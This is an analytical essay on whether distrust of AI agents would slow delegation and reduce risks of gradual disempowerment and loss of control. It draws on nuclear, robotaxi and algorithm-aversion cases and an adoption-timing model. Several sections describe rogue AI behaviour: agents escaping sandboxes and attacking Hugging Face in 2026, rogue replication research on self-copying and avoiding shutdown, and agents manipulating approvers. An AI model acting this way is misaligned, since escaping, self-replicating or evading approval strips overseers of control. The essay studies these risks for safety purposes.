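# Would hostility to AI agents slow delegation in ways that help safety?

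## What delegation to AI agents means and how hostility could change it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as buying goods, writing code or moving money, rather than only answering questions. Companies and private users have delegated a growing share of their work to these agents, and in 2026 some agents escaped the control of the people responsible for them and did damage. People and firms may respond with hostility, meaning that they distrust AI agents in general and ban them, refuse them access or add extra checks. This could help safety, because slower delegation leaves people with more influence and more time to fix what goes wrong. But it could harm safety if the work goes to AI anyway in places where no employer or regulator can see it.

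### From suggesting a payment to making one

Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system so that no person does it or checks each step. It comes in degrees. Suppose someone wants to buy a washing machine. An agent that only suggests compares models and recommends one, and the buyer then pays on the shop's website. An agent that prepares the payment fills the basket and enters the address and card details, but the buyer has to press the button to pay. An agent that pays alone follows an instruction given in advance, such as to buy a certain model once the price drops below £400, and can complete the purchase while the buyer is asleep.

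Engineers have already built the distinction between preparing a purchase and paying for it into technical standards. The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, has a mode called "Human Present", in which the user sees the finished basket and signs it. The approval screen must run on fixed code with no language model, because the designers treat the agent as a potential attacker. In the other mode, "Human Not Present", the user signs a set of limits beforehand. The agent later assembles a purchase and signs it with its own digital key, and the shop and the payment provider check the purchase against the limits. The user keeps some control, but exercises all of it in advance and only over what they thought to include in the limits.

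In *The Mills Review*, a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) expected many financial firms and their customers to move in this direction by 2030, though few parts of the industry would become entirely autonomous. The rules for agents that make payments on their own were still unfinished in autumn 2026. According to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026), the FCA was planning a framework for agents' identity, their delegated authority and who is responsible for them. A month later, PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported that bankers were still worried that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

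How much an agent does alone doesn't depend only on how capable it is. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) ranked agents by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At the highest, the user is an observer who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. A very capable agent can rank low on this scale if its developer makes it consult the user before each action.

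Hostility can change delegation without removing an agent. After a scare, a firm might keep its purchasing agent but add an approval button. Whether this reduces delegation depends on how staff use the button. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", where users lose interest and approve whatever appears. If staff click without reading, nobody is checking the payments, even though the firm has an approval step.

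### Escapes and outbreaks

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it. A rogue outbreak is an episode in which rogue AI systems cause damage that the public notices, whether or not the systems copy themselves.

The copying comes from an older, narrower idea. In 2024 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which agents obtain money and computing power, copy themselves onto new machines and avoid shutdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, adds the worry that evolution would favour copies that hide better or earn more, and these would crowd out the others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also wrote threat models, and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) points out that self-replication is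 a core capability in all of them.

When METR wrote, this was mostly a forecast. Black, Stickland and colleagues then built a test for it, RepliBench, which splits replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's servers, getting the copy to run on other computers, and staying there for a long time. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many of the component tasks but posed no credible threat. By May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* had reported experiments in which publicly available models completed a whole chain of hacking and copying. The paper distinguishes people who deliberately release a self-copying agent from an agent that copies itself on its own initiative. An agent acting alone faces extra obstacles, because a rogue version of a leading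 model would have to steal or rebuild its own weights and might need specialised hardware to run them.

A single escape from a test is a much smaller event. Developers test agents inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and sometimes an agent gets out. If the developer notices and stops it before it harms anyone, the AI has briefly gone rogue but has not caused an outbreak. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, grade such events by severity. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and of the greatest severity, such as human extinction. They warn that without such a scale, people may raise false alarms over minor events and then dismiss the larger danger as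 speculation.

An escape becomes an outbreak when it reaches outsiders, as happened in 2026 when agents broke out of their sandboxes at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Publicity may contribute more to hostility than severity does, because an escape can't make people distrust agents unless they hear about it, and even a modest escape can cause distrust if it is widely reported.

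### Distrust, friction and refusal

"Hostility" here covers distrust, friction and refusal. Distrust is a belief that agents are likely to misbehave. Friction is anything that makes an agent slower or harder to use, such as a required approval, a login page that the agent cannot pass without help, or a limit on what it may access. Refusal is a decision not to deal with agents at all, such as an employer's ban or a website's block. A shopper who feels uneasy about the washing-machine agent distrusts it. A bank adds friction if it demands a code from the shopper's phone before releasing the money, and a shop that turns away every automated buyer is refusing to deal with agents.

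Opinion polls measure distrust, but they are a risky guide to whether people refuse to use AI agents or companies block them. The research for the Mills Review included a survey of more than 5,000 UK consumers, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, a law firm's summary, says that between a quarter and a third expressed negative views of AI in financial services and 68% were concerned about misuse of their data. Only 16% used AI for their personal finances, mostly to explain or compare things. Yet the Mills Review also reports that about 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, so trust was more common than use, and that one adult in five was open to AI making decisions for them. These figures don't show how many people had turned down an agent or how many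 banks had blocked one.

The gap has several causes. People who answer polls often don't decide whether agents are used. An employee may have to work with an agent they distrust, and a bank's customers have no say over the software in its back office. People who distrust an agent may also still use it if a spending limit or a confirmation message reassures them enough. And a firm can refuse agents without distrusting them much, for instance because nobody has settled who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

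Hostility probably still affects some delegation. The FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* predicts that consumers will delegate more decisions to autonomous agents as their trust increases. If that is right, a collapse of trust should slow them down. But the prediction is about people making their own choices with their own money, so it is much weaker evidence about companies whose competitors already use agents.

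### Two dangers, one of which needs no disobedience

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that this could happen without AI systems coordinating to seize power, because institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, and that need would fade. If agents like the washing-machine buyer chose suppliers, hired staff and placed investments across an economy, people could end up making few important decisions even though every agent stayed within its limits and did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not sufficient. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological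 progress continues without interruption. A wave of refusals would at least interrupt the use of AI, even if laboratories kept improving it.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Definitions vary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it as the point where an operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The report lists three conditions that would all have to be met: AI systems able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and an environment that gives them the access and opportunity to do so.

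Obedient AI can produce gradual disempowerment but not loss of control, because a system that stops on command is still under control. Someone could order an AI system to break free, which the report treats as a serious possibility, but once nobody can stop the system, it is no longer obedient. The distinction is less clear for "passive" loss of control, where society relies on AI so heavily that human control withers. The report excludes this case in a footnote, and it is close to gradual disempowerment.

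### The brake argument and the displacement argument

The brake argument is that hostility slows delegation and thereby lowers these risks. It fails unless all four of its steps hold. Outbreaks have to cause distrust of agents in general, not just of the company whose agent misbehaved. That distrust has to lead to refusal by people with the power to refuse. Refusal has to reduce the total amount of delegation, which it does not do if a firm bans one agent and buys another. Finally, less delegation has to mean less risk.

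In The Rogue Replication Timeline, an alternative version of the scenario *AI 2027*, the early part of this chain goes well, and constant crises caused by rogue AI create a lasting political will to coordinate. Because the scenario is fiction, it shows only that the sequence is coherent.

Delegating less lowers the risk of gradual disempowerment fairly directly, because people continue to participate through the work they keep. For loss of control, what agents are allowed to access matters more than how many tasks they do. The *International AI Safety Report* stresses three factors: how critical the systems around an agent are, what the agent can reach, and which actions it is permitted to take. A single agent with authority over a cloud provider's accounts could add far more danger than a thousand agents that recommend washing machines. Stix and colleagues accordingly recommend cutting each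 system's permissions to the minimum its task requires. A firm can impose this kind of friction and still use agents.

According to the displacement argument, hostility moves delegation into channels where it is harder to see and harder to hold anyone accountable. This requires that the incentive to automate survive refusal, and there is a decent case that it does. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up, and an employee who ignores a company ban still saves the same hours. Hiding AI use also has to be easy, as it is for anyone with a phone and a personal account. When these conditions hold, the result is hidden use, meaning AI use that the affected employer, customer, website or regulator cannot see.

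For a given task, hidden use also has to be more dangerous than the open use it replaces. It often would be, because the payment protocol's signed limits and receipts exist only where the shop and the payment provider know they are dealing with an agent. An agent that passes itself off as a human customer leaves no such record. But an employee with a private chatbot account may be unable to connect it to the company's payment system, in which case the hidden agent can do less damage than the official one could.

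The brake and displacement arguments can both be partly true. Imagine a firm whose agent pays 100 invoices a week until the managers ban it. The staff go back to paying 70 by hand and quietly run the other 30 through an agent on somebody's personal account. Delegation has fallen by 70%, consistent with the brake argument, but the remaining 30 payments no longer have spending limits or records, consistent with the displacement argument. The ban helps against gradual disempowerment because people are again doing work that the agent had taken over. Whether it also reduces the risk of loss of control depends on what that personal account can access.

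## Before 2025: what distrust did to algorithms, nuclear power and robotaxis

There were few AI agents to refuse before 2025, so the evidence on how distrust affects the use of a technology comes from older cases. Psychologists have studied people who stopped using forecasting algorithms. Germany and Japan shut down nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and in 2023 California ordered one company's driverless taxis off its roads. The questions for each case are whether use of the technology fell and for how long, what replaced it, and whether the replacement was safer and easier to inspect.

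### Avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err

Statistical formulas usually predict better than people do, but people often choose the human forecast anyway. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tries to explain why. The paper uses "algorithm" to mean any formula or rule that makes forecasts from evidence, which is much simpler than an AI agent and takes no actions of its own.

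In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used information about real applicants, such as test scores and interview ratings, to predict how well each one would do compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch the model make 15 predictions, make 15 themselves, do both, or skip this stage. Participants learned the true result after each prediction. Everyone then had to choose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on all ten of a new set of applicants, earning a dollar for each accurate forecast.

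People who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it, although betting on it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. Watching the model lowered average confidence in it from about 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, while participants who saw their own, larger errors lost little confidence in themselves. Across the five studies, 741 people saw the model and a human forecaster side by side. The model did better in 83% of cases, but these people were still among the least likely to choose it. The pattern also appeared in a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers, where the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model.

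The effect was consistent but partial. In the largest study, with 1,036 online participants, most of those who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast bet on it, whether or not they had seen it perform. The share was 63% among those who had not seen it perform and 55% among those who had. Inflated expectations may explain part of the drop. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six correctly.

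Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference in six experiments, in which ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Dietvorst and colleagues mainly studied what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list a desire for agency among the other causes of distrust, and some people will presumably want to make a decision themselves however well the software does it.

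Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use algorithms when they don't see the errors, or don't see the algorithm at all, as is often the case for patients in a doctor's office. They also noticed that participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger's forecasts than against their own, and suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm might replace. If this carries over to AI agents, employees may turn against an agent while the managers who decide whether to keep it do not.

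In the three experiments of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), a follow-up by the same researchers, participants again chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Those who could adjust the algorithm's output were considerably more likely to choose it, and they made better forecasts as a result. The preference held even when the researchers severely restricted the adjustments.

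This is a problem for the brake argument. A firm that responds to a scare by letting staff edit or approve an agent's work adds friction, but it may also remove their reason for refusing the agent. If the edits are small, the agent still makes nearly all of the decision. Distrust could then lead to more agents with approval buttons but hardly reduce delegation.

The experiments don't show how long people stay away from an algorithm, because the laboratory versions took about 20 minutes and measured one choice. People who rejected the algorithm relied on human judgement, which was less accurate and probably harder to inspect, since anyone can read the weights in a formula but not the reasons behind a hunch. A survey cited by Dietvorst and colleagues provides some evidence of the same loss of accuracy outside the laboratory. Many of the 240 firms surveyed did not use algorithms for forecasting,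 and those that did made fewer errors, though the firms that avoided them may have had reasons unrelated to distrust.

### Reactors closed after Fukushima

Nuclear power shows what happens when distrust of a technology reaches people who can shut it down. Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear plants before 2011. Protests against them began in the 1970s, and public concern grew after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. An earlier government had negotiated a 2022 deadline for ending nuclear power, but Angela Merkel's government postponed the last closure to the 2030s. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, an estimated 250,000 people demonstrated across Germany. Within months the government had permanently closed eight of the country's 17 reactors and restored the 2022 deadline.

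The first two steps of the brake argument clearly held here. An accident at a Japanese plant turned Germans against reactors in general, including those run by unrelated companies, and the state had the power to act on that distrust. Germany's long history of opposition to nuclear power probably helped. Fukushima revived an existing plan, so it is weaker evidence of how a single accident would affect a technology without organised opponents.

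In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated what replaced the electricity from the closed nuclear plants. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about electricity demand, weather, prices and individual power plants, and used it to predict how much each plant would generate in every hour from 2010 to 2017, with and without the closures. The difference between the two predictions was their estimate of the closures' effect. Simply comparing the years before and after 2011 would have been misleading, because Germany was also building wind and solar farms and fuel prices were changing. They had records for individual plants only from 2015 onwards, so the results for earlier years depend more on the model.

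Averaged over the phase-out period, nuclear output was 53.2 terawatt-hours a year lower than it would otherwise have been, a fall of 38%. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) The main replacements were:

| Source | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Hard coal | +28.5 terawatt-hours |
| Net imports | +10.2 terawatt-hours |
| Natural gas | +8.3 terawatt-hours |

Burning more coal and gas raised carbon dioxide emissions by 36.3 million tonnes, or 13%, and put more soot, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides into the air. Using earlier research on how air pollution affects health, Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the closures caused more than 1,100 extra deaths a year. They put the total cost of the closures at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from the deaths.

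In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered their estimate of the phase-out's cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Deaths still account for most of that cost, so the earlier estimate of 1,100 deaths may also be too high, unless the revision mainly changed the monetary value they placed on each death. They still conclude that the phase-out looks worthwhile only to someone who greatly exaggerates how likely a nuclear accident is or how much it would cost.

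Germany's reactor closures permanently reduced its use of nuclear power, but for at least eight years the replacement was more harmful. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that coal and imports made up most of the lost output, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables, and that the effects persisted through 2019. A separate analysis of all 17 closures, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also found that they increased avoidable carbon emissions. The closures may still have pushed Germany to build clean power faster, since the government raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30% to 35% after the decision.

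It is less clear whether coal was easier to inspect. Power plants report their emissions and monitoring stations measure the air around them, which made the study by Jarvis and colleagues possible. But nobody can trace a particular death to a particular plant. Deschenes thinks this helps explain why 81% of Germans still supported the phase-out in 2015, since a reactor accident is visible and deaths from air pollution are not. People who had refused nuclear power therefore got little feedback about the harm their refusal was doing.

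After Japan stopped producing nuclear power, electricity prices rose, and people made up for part of the lost electricity by using less. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) found that more people then died in very cold weather. They put deaths from the Fukushima accident at an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. If the pattern they measured held across the whole country, more people than that probably died within four years because of higher electricity prices.

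That comparison depends on extrapolating to places outside their data. It also attributes the evacuation deaths to the accident, although they resulted from a precaution against radiation, not from radiation itself. Counting them as deaths from caution would make the cautious response look even more harmful. Either way, the Japanese case adds the possibility that people will go without something they need, which a search for substitutes can miss.

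Nuclear power is the clearest case of distrust producing a more harmful substitute. Germany substituted coal because it still needed the electricity, coal plants could supply it, and their harm attracted less attention than the harm people feared from nuclear power. The displacement argument similarly requires that firms still want the work done and have a less conspicuous way to do it.

### Cruise left the road and Waymo grew

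Robotaxis are closer to AI agents, because they act without anyone checking each action. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, then ran over her. According to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023), the Cruise car stopped on top of her and then tried to pull over, dragging her another 20 feet.

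Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) set no end date. The DMV acted partly because of the injury, but its order (California DMV, 2023) also said that Cruise had failed to disclose the pulling-over manoeuvre when they met the day after the accident, and that this made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown officials the full video.

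Use of Cruise's robotaxis never recovered. General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension had given a rival more than a year to grow, but GM's stated reasons make it hard to tell how much distrust contributed to the exit.

Some officials wanted to do more than remove Cruise. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu repeated the city's call for the California Public Utilities Commission, which shares authority over driverless cars with the DMV, to reverse its approval of their unlimited expansion. A reversal would also have affected Waymo, Cruise's main rival. Instead, in August 2026 the commission gave Waymo permission to operate in 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego.

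By then Waymo was a much larger business than Cruise had ever been. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities where the public could use Waymo's service in September 2026. Tens of thousands of people had signed up for access in the three newest, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars and cited a report that the company wanted 20,000 within 14 months.

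In California, where the accident happened, Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to the commission's data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Earlier that year, Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Weekly rides fell from about 315,000 in June to an average of about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to about 357,000 in September after freeway driving resumed. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with the pause, although the data don't prove that the pause caused it. If it did, losing freeway access reduced Waymo's rides for a summer but left most of the service running.

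So distrust removed one operator from California's roads but did not stop the technology. Distrust may have slowed its spread, since two growing companies might have carried more passengers by 2026 than Waymo did alone, though nobody can observe that alternative. The later figures are hard to reconcile with lasting public rejection of driverless cars.

The first step of the brake argument requires distrust to spread from one culprit to the whole technology. That happened in Germany after Fukushima but mostly not in California, at least among the people who decided. The DMV complained partly about what Cruise had told it, which gave regulators a reason to treat Cruise differently from Waymo. Passengers could also switch to another robotaxi company. German voters faced a decision about an entire industry, which many had opposed for decades. After a rogue outbreak, an AI company whose agents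 were not involved would have a strong reason to present itself as different from the culprit, like Waymo.

The evidence on safety is encouraging but limited. Hubbard reports that Waymo's collisions in California fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, even though its cars drove 18% more miles. The third-quarter rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles was the lowest in seven quarters of data. The commission counts any contact, however minor. These figures compare Waymo only with its own past, so they can't show that it is safer than Cruise was or than the human drivers whose passengers it took.

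Inspection worked better for robotaxis than in the other two cases. The commission's data cover collisions, miles driven with and without passengers, and how often remote staff had to help a car, which was about four times per 100 rides. The public version omits the number of trips in each area. Still, the DMV had punished a company for allegedly withholding information, and outsiders could follow the remaining company's performance from quarter to quarter. Refusing a particular operator over its conduct seems to have done less damage than Germany's refusal of a whole technology.

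### Why the comparisons only go so far

The brake argument concerns effects that the experiments and energy studies did not measure. Dietvorst and colleagues counted the accuracy lost when participants rejected the algorithm. A firm that rejects an agent and gives the work back to its staff may lose accuracy in the same way, but people regain some influence over what the firm does. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment could reasonably accept more mistakes in exchange. Rejecting nuclear power had a worse result because the coal used instead brought no such benefit.

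The verdict on Germany's nuclear closures also depends on how much danger they avoided. Jarvis and colleagues could compare deaths from coal with estimates of what a nuclear accident would cost, and even the largest estimates were too small to justify the closures. There is no agreed estimate for loss of control over AI. If the danger is as large as some researchers fear, replacing agents with something that also does serious harm could still be worthwhile. If it is small, hostility to agents could do more harm than good, as the closures did.

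Enforcement was also easier in the older cases. The DMV could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road with a single order because the company needed permits to run them, and the German government could close a reactor because it knew where every reactor was. Most AI agents need no such permit. Employers, banks and websites each decide separately whether to refuse them, and a ban by one leaves the agent available everywhere else.

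The biggest difference between these cases and AI agents is that people can use agents in secret. Nuclear reactors and driverless cars are hard to hide, and participants in the laboratory studies had to tell the researchers whether they were relying on the model. An employee can reject an agent in a staff meeting and then use one on a private phone. The older cases therefore provide little evidence of how often people go on using a technology in secret after others have refused it. They may also make the harm from refusal look easier to measure than it will be for AI. German coal plants reported their emissions, so researchers could later estimate the damage, but employers have no comparable record of the work their staff hand to agents on their own accounts.

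## 2025: the argument that slower delegation preserves human control

The older cases show how distrust affected the use of a technology, but they can't show why people might want AI to take over work slowly even when it does the work well. In 2025, researchers made two arguments for slower delegation. One group argued that institutions treat people decently partly because they need them, and another argued that society becomes easier to harm as AI systems gain more access. In an economic model from 2024, waiting can also be worthwhile because nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is. Together these make the best case for the brake argument, although none of the researchers was writing about hostility after a rogue outbreak.

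### Why institutions might stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken the two ways people influence large institutions. People vote, strike and choose what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because companies and governments need their work and cooperation to function. This second kind is easy to overlook, since no institution has ever managed without it.

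The economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output and that workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the buyer earns money too. If AI agents do most jobs more cheaply, wages shrink, households have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what households want. Strikes also become less effective once an employer can replace the strikers with software. After earlier automation, people moved into work that machines couldn't do, but that may not happen again if AI can compete with them at nearly all mental work.

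The economy could keep growing as people lose influence over it. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford basics such as land and energy because AI systems outbid them.

Culture has depended on people too, because ideas needed human audiences to repeat them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems produce much of what people read, and also read and pass on each other's work, an idea could spread without benefiting people. AI could also test persuasive messages faster than people learn to resist them.

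Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have to keep the population productive and avoid giving orders that soldiers would refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to today's "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens. Automated policing and weapons would remove the soldiers' power to refuse, and could also let a government stop a protest before it grew.

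Kulveit and colleagues think that when either the economy or the state behaves badly, it is more likely to damage the other than to be restrained by it. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and so win laws and attitudes that favour more automation. Fixing a problem in one place can also move it to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, households can afford to live, but they then rely on a state that no longer needs them.

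Nobody has observed the whole chain of events this argument describes. The closest evidence is the comparison with oil states, but those states still need human soldiers and officials. If the argument is right, each job that stays with a person preserves some of the dependence on people, and so protects human influence. The effect is the same whether a firm refuses agents because it fears another outbreak or because it is concerned about democracy.

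Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI may own, or tax AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They also want cultural norms against AI that is "overly autonomous or insufficiently accountable". Such a norm is more selective than hostility as defined here, because it would apply to an agent that hires and fires staff with nobody answerable for it, but not to one that recommends washing machines.

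"Gradual Disempowerment" describes limits on delegation to AI as stopgaps, useful mainly as steps towards something more robust. It argues that they are unlikely to hold for long, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and companies may hand authority to AI regardless of the law. It also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

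### How delegation builds a "state of vulnerability"

Loss of control is a more sudden danger, but it too may depend on decisions that people made years earlier. Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which an advanced AI system has, or could obtain on its own, enough access, permissions, resources and ability to cause loss of control once something goes wrong. The term applies even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

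Loss of control could begin with misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or with an ordinary malfunction. Stix and colleagues give the example of older GPT models which, when users asked about a certain rare string of letters, explained the word "distribute" instead. That was harmless in a chatbot, but a similarly unpredictable fault might not be in a system that controls part of a power grid. They conclude that society could still lose control of AI even after researchers had solved alignment.

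People can create this situation through a series of sensible decisions. Suppose an electricity company has an agent that summarises fault reports. The summaries are good, so the company lets the agent draft repair instructions for engineers to approve. The engineers approve nearly all of them, so the company lets the agent send routine instructions itself. Then a storm overwhelms the control room, and the agent gets permission to reroute power. Each step saves time and nothing bad happens, but a flaw in the agent that would once have produced a bad summary could now cause a blackout.

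Stix and colleagues distinguish what a system is technically able to do from what it is permitted to do. An agent may be able to open a social media site, for example, but not have permission to post there. Friction can limit either. The electricity company could leave the agent disconnected from the grid controls, or connect it and require an engineer to approve each change. Leaving it disconnected is safer if the agent might manipulate the engineer or find a way around the approval step.

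An AI could also exploit security flaws to gain access that no one granted it. Public hostility would do less to prevent this, because banning agents from a company's systems doesn't fix the flaws in those systems. Still, a company that has connected fewer things to AI leaves less for a rogue AI to take over.

Stix and colleagues think society should try to avoid a state of vulnerability but probably won't, because the economic and strategic rewards for giving AI more access are too large. They therefore also recommend layers of testing, monitoring and emergency planning to keep a state of vulnerability from leading to disaster. The weakest part of their case is the claim that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control. They offer no probabilities, and a malfunction in a system with wide access might just cause an expensive accident. Their claim that more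 access makes any failure more serious is much easier to accept, and it is enough to support the brake argument.

### What people could do with a delay

If strong incentives make a state of vulnerability likely in the end, hostility can probably only postpone it. Whether the delay helps depends on what people do in the meantime.

One benefit of slower delegation is that people can still change their minds. A company that still has staff who can do its accounts can switch off an accounting agent the day it misbehaves. A company that dismissed those staff five years ago may have to keep the agent running while it looks for replacements. A country that has stopped training air traffic controllers or tax inspectors may face the same problem.

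However, skills can disappear before AI takes over the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human abilities they think AI will soon replace, which makes replacement more necessary. Hostility prevents this only if people believe it will last. A student who expects employers to lift their bans on AI within two years still has little reason to train as a bookkeeper.

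Delay may also preserve bargaining power. Workers who can stop a business by striking and citizens whose taxes the government needs are in a good position to demand rules about which decisions AI may make. They would have much less to bargain with once the jobs were gone. This is a reason to slow down early, before most people feel any loss.

Finally, slower delegation could give people time to find out how dangerous the technology is and to build better safeguards. They might not use the time that way, and the laboratories could keep making their models more capable while customers stayed away. Firms that later dropped their bans would then hand work to much stronger agents without having worked with weaker ones.

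### A model of when to wait

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly a society should adopt a new technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In the model, every sector of the economy starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster would do damage in every sector that uses the new technology, and some of those sectors couldn't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming.

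A planner who cares about total output should switch a sector only when this condition holds (slightly rearranged here):

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [ Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ) ]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching, which is the new technology's output minus the old one's. Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector.

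The right side is the expected loss. Here μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would then be stuck with the new technology. The bracket is the loss from being stuck. The sector permanently loses its old output and suffers damage, δQₙ, that exceeds the new technology's output. The growth rates of the old and new technologies are gₒ and gₙ, and ρ is the discount rate, which makes future output count for less than present output.

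As time passes without a disaster, the new technology pulls further ahead of the old one, which raises the gain. μ also falls, because each quiet year makes a disaster seem less likely. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should therefore switch first, and dangerous ones much later.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. The figures below come from applying the condition to a sector where the damage would be three times output, with the gain and the loss given as shares of what the old technology would produce at that time.

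| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Gain from switching | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 96% |
| 20 | 8% | 13% | 44% |
| 40 | 3% | 27% | 19% |

This sector should switch after about 35 years, but the inputs are too rough for the exact date to mean much. For instance, the 20% figure is double AI experts' median answer to a survey question about existential risk.

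More surprisingly, faster progress can justify slower adoption. If the new technology grows 1.8 percentage points faster than the old one instead of 0.6, full adoption should take almost 60 years. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Another is that fast growth makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters relatively little. This holds only if the potential damage is large; otherwise, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

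Companies left to themselves would switch too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Almost anything that makes adoption somewhat more expensive could therefore help, including friction after a rogue outbreak.

But hostility resembles a uniform tax across sectors, and Acemoglu and Lensman show that such a tax delays adoption without changing its order. Companies still adopt the technology first in the sectors where they have least to lose, even if the public would suffer most there. Acemoglu and Lensman prefer taxes tailored to each sector, or a rule that keeps the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has proved fairly safe. Hostility could do better than a uniform tax if customers boycotted the most dangerous uses,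 because companies would then bear more of the harm. However, people tend to react to dangers they can see, as Germans did when they closed reactors and burned more coal.

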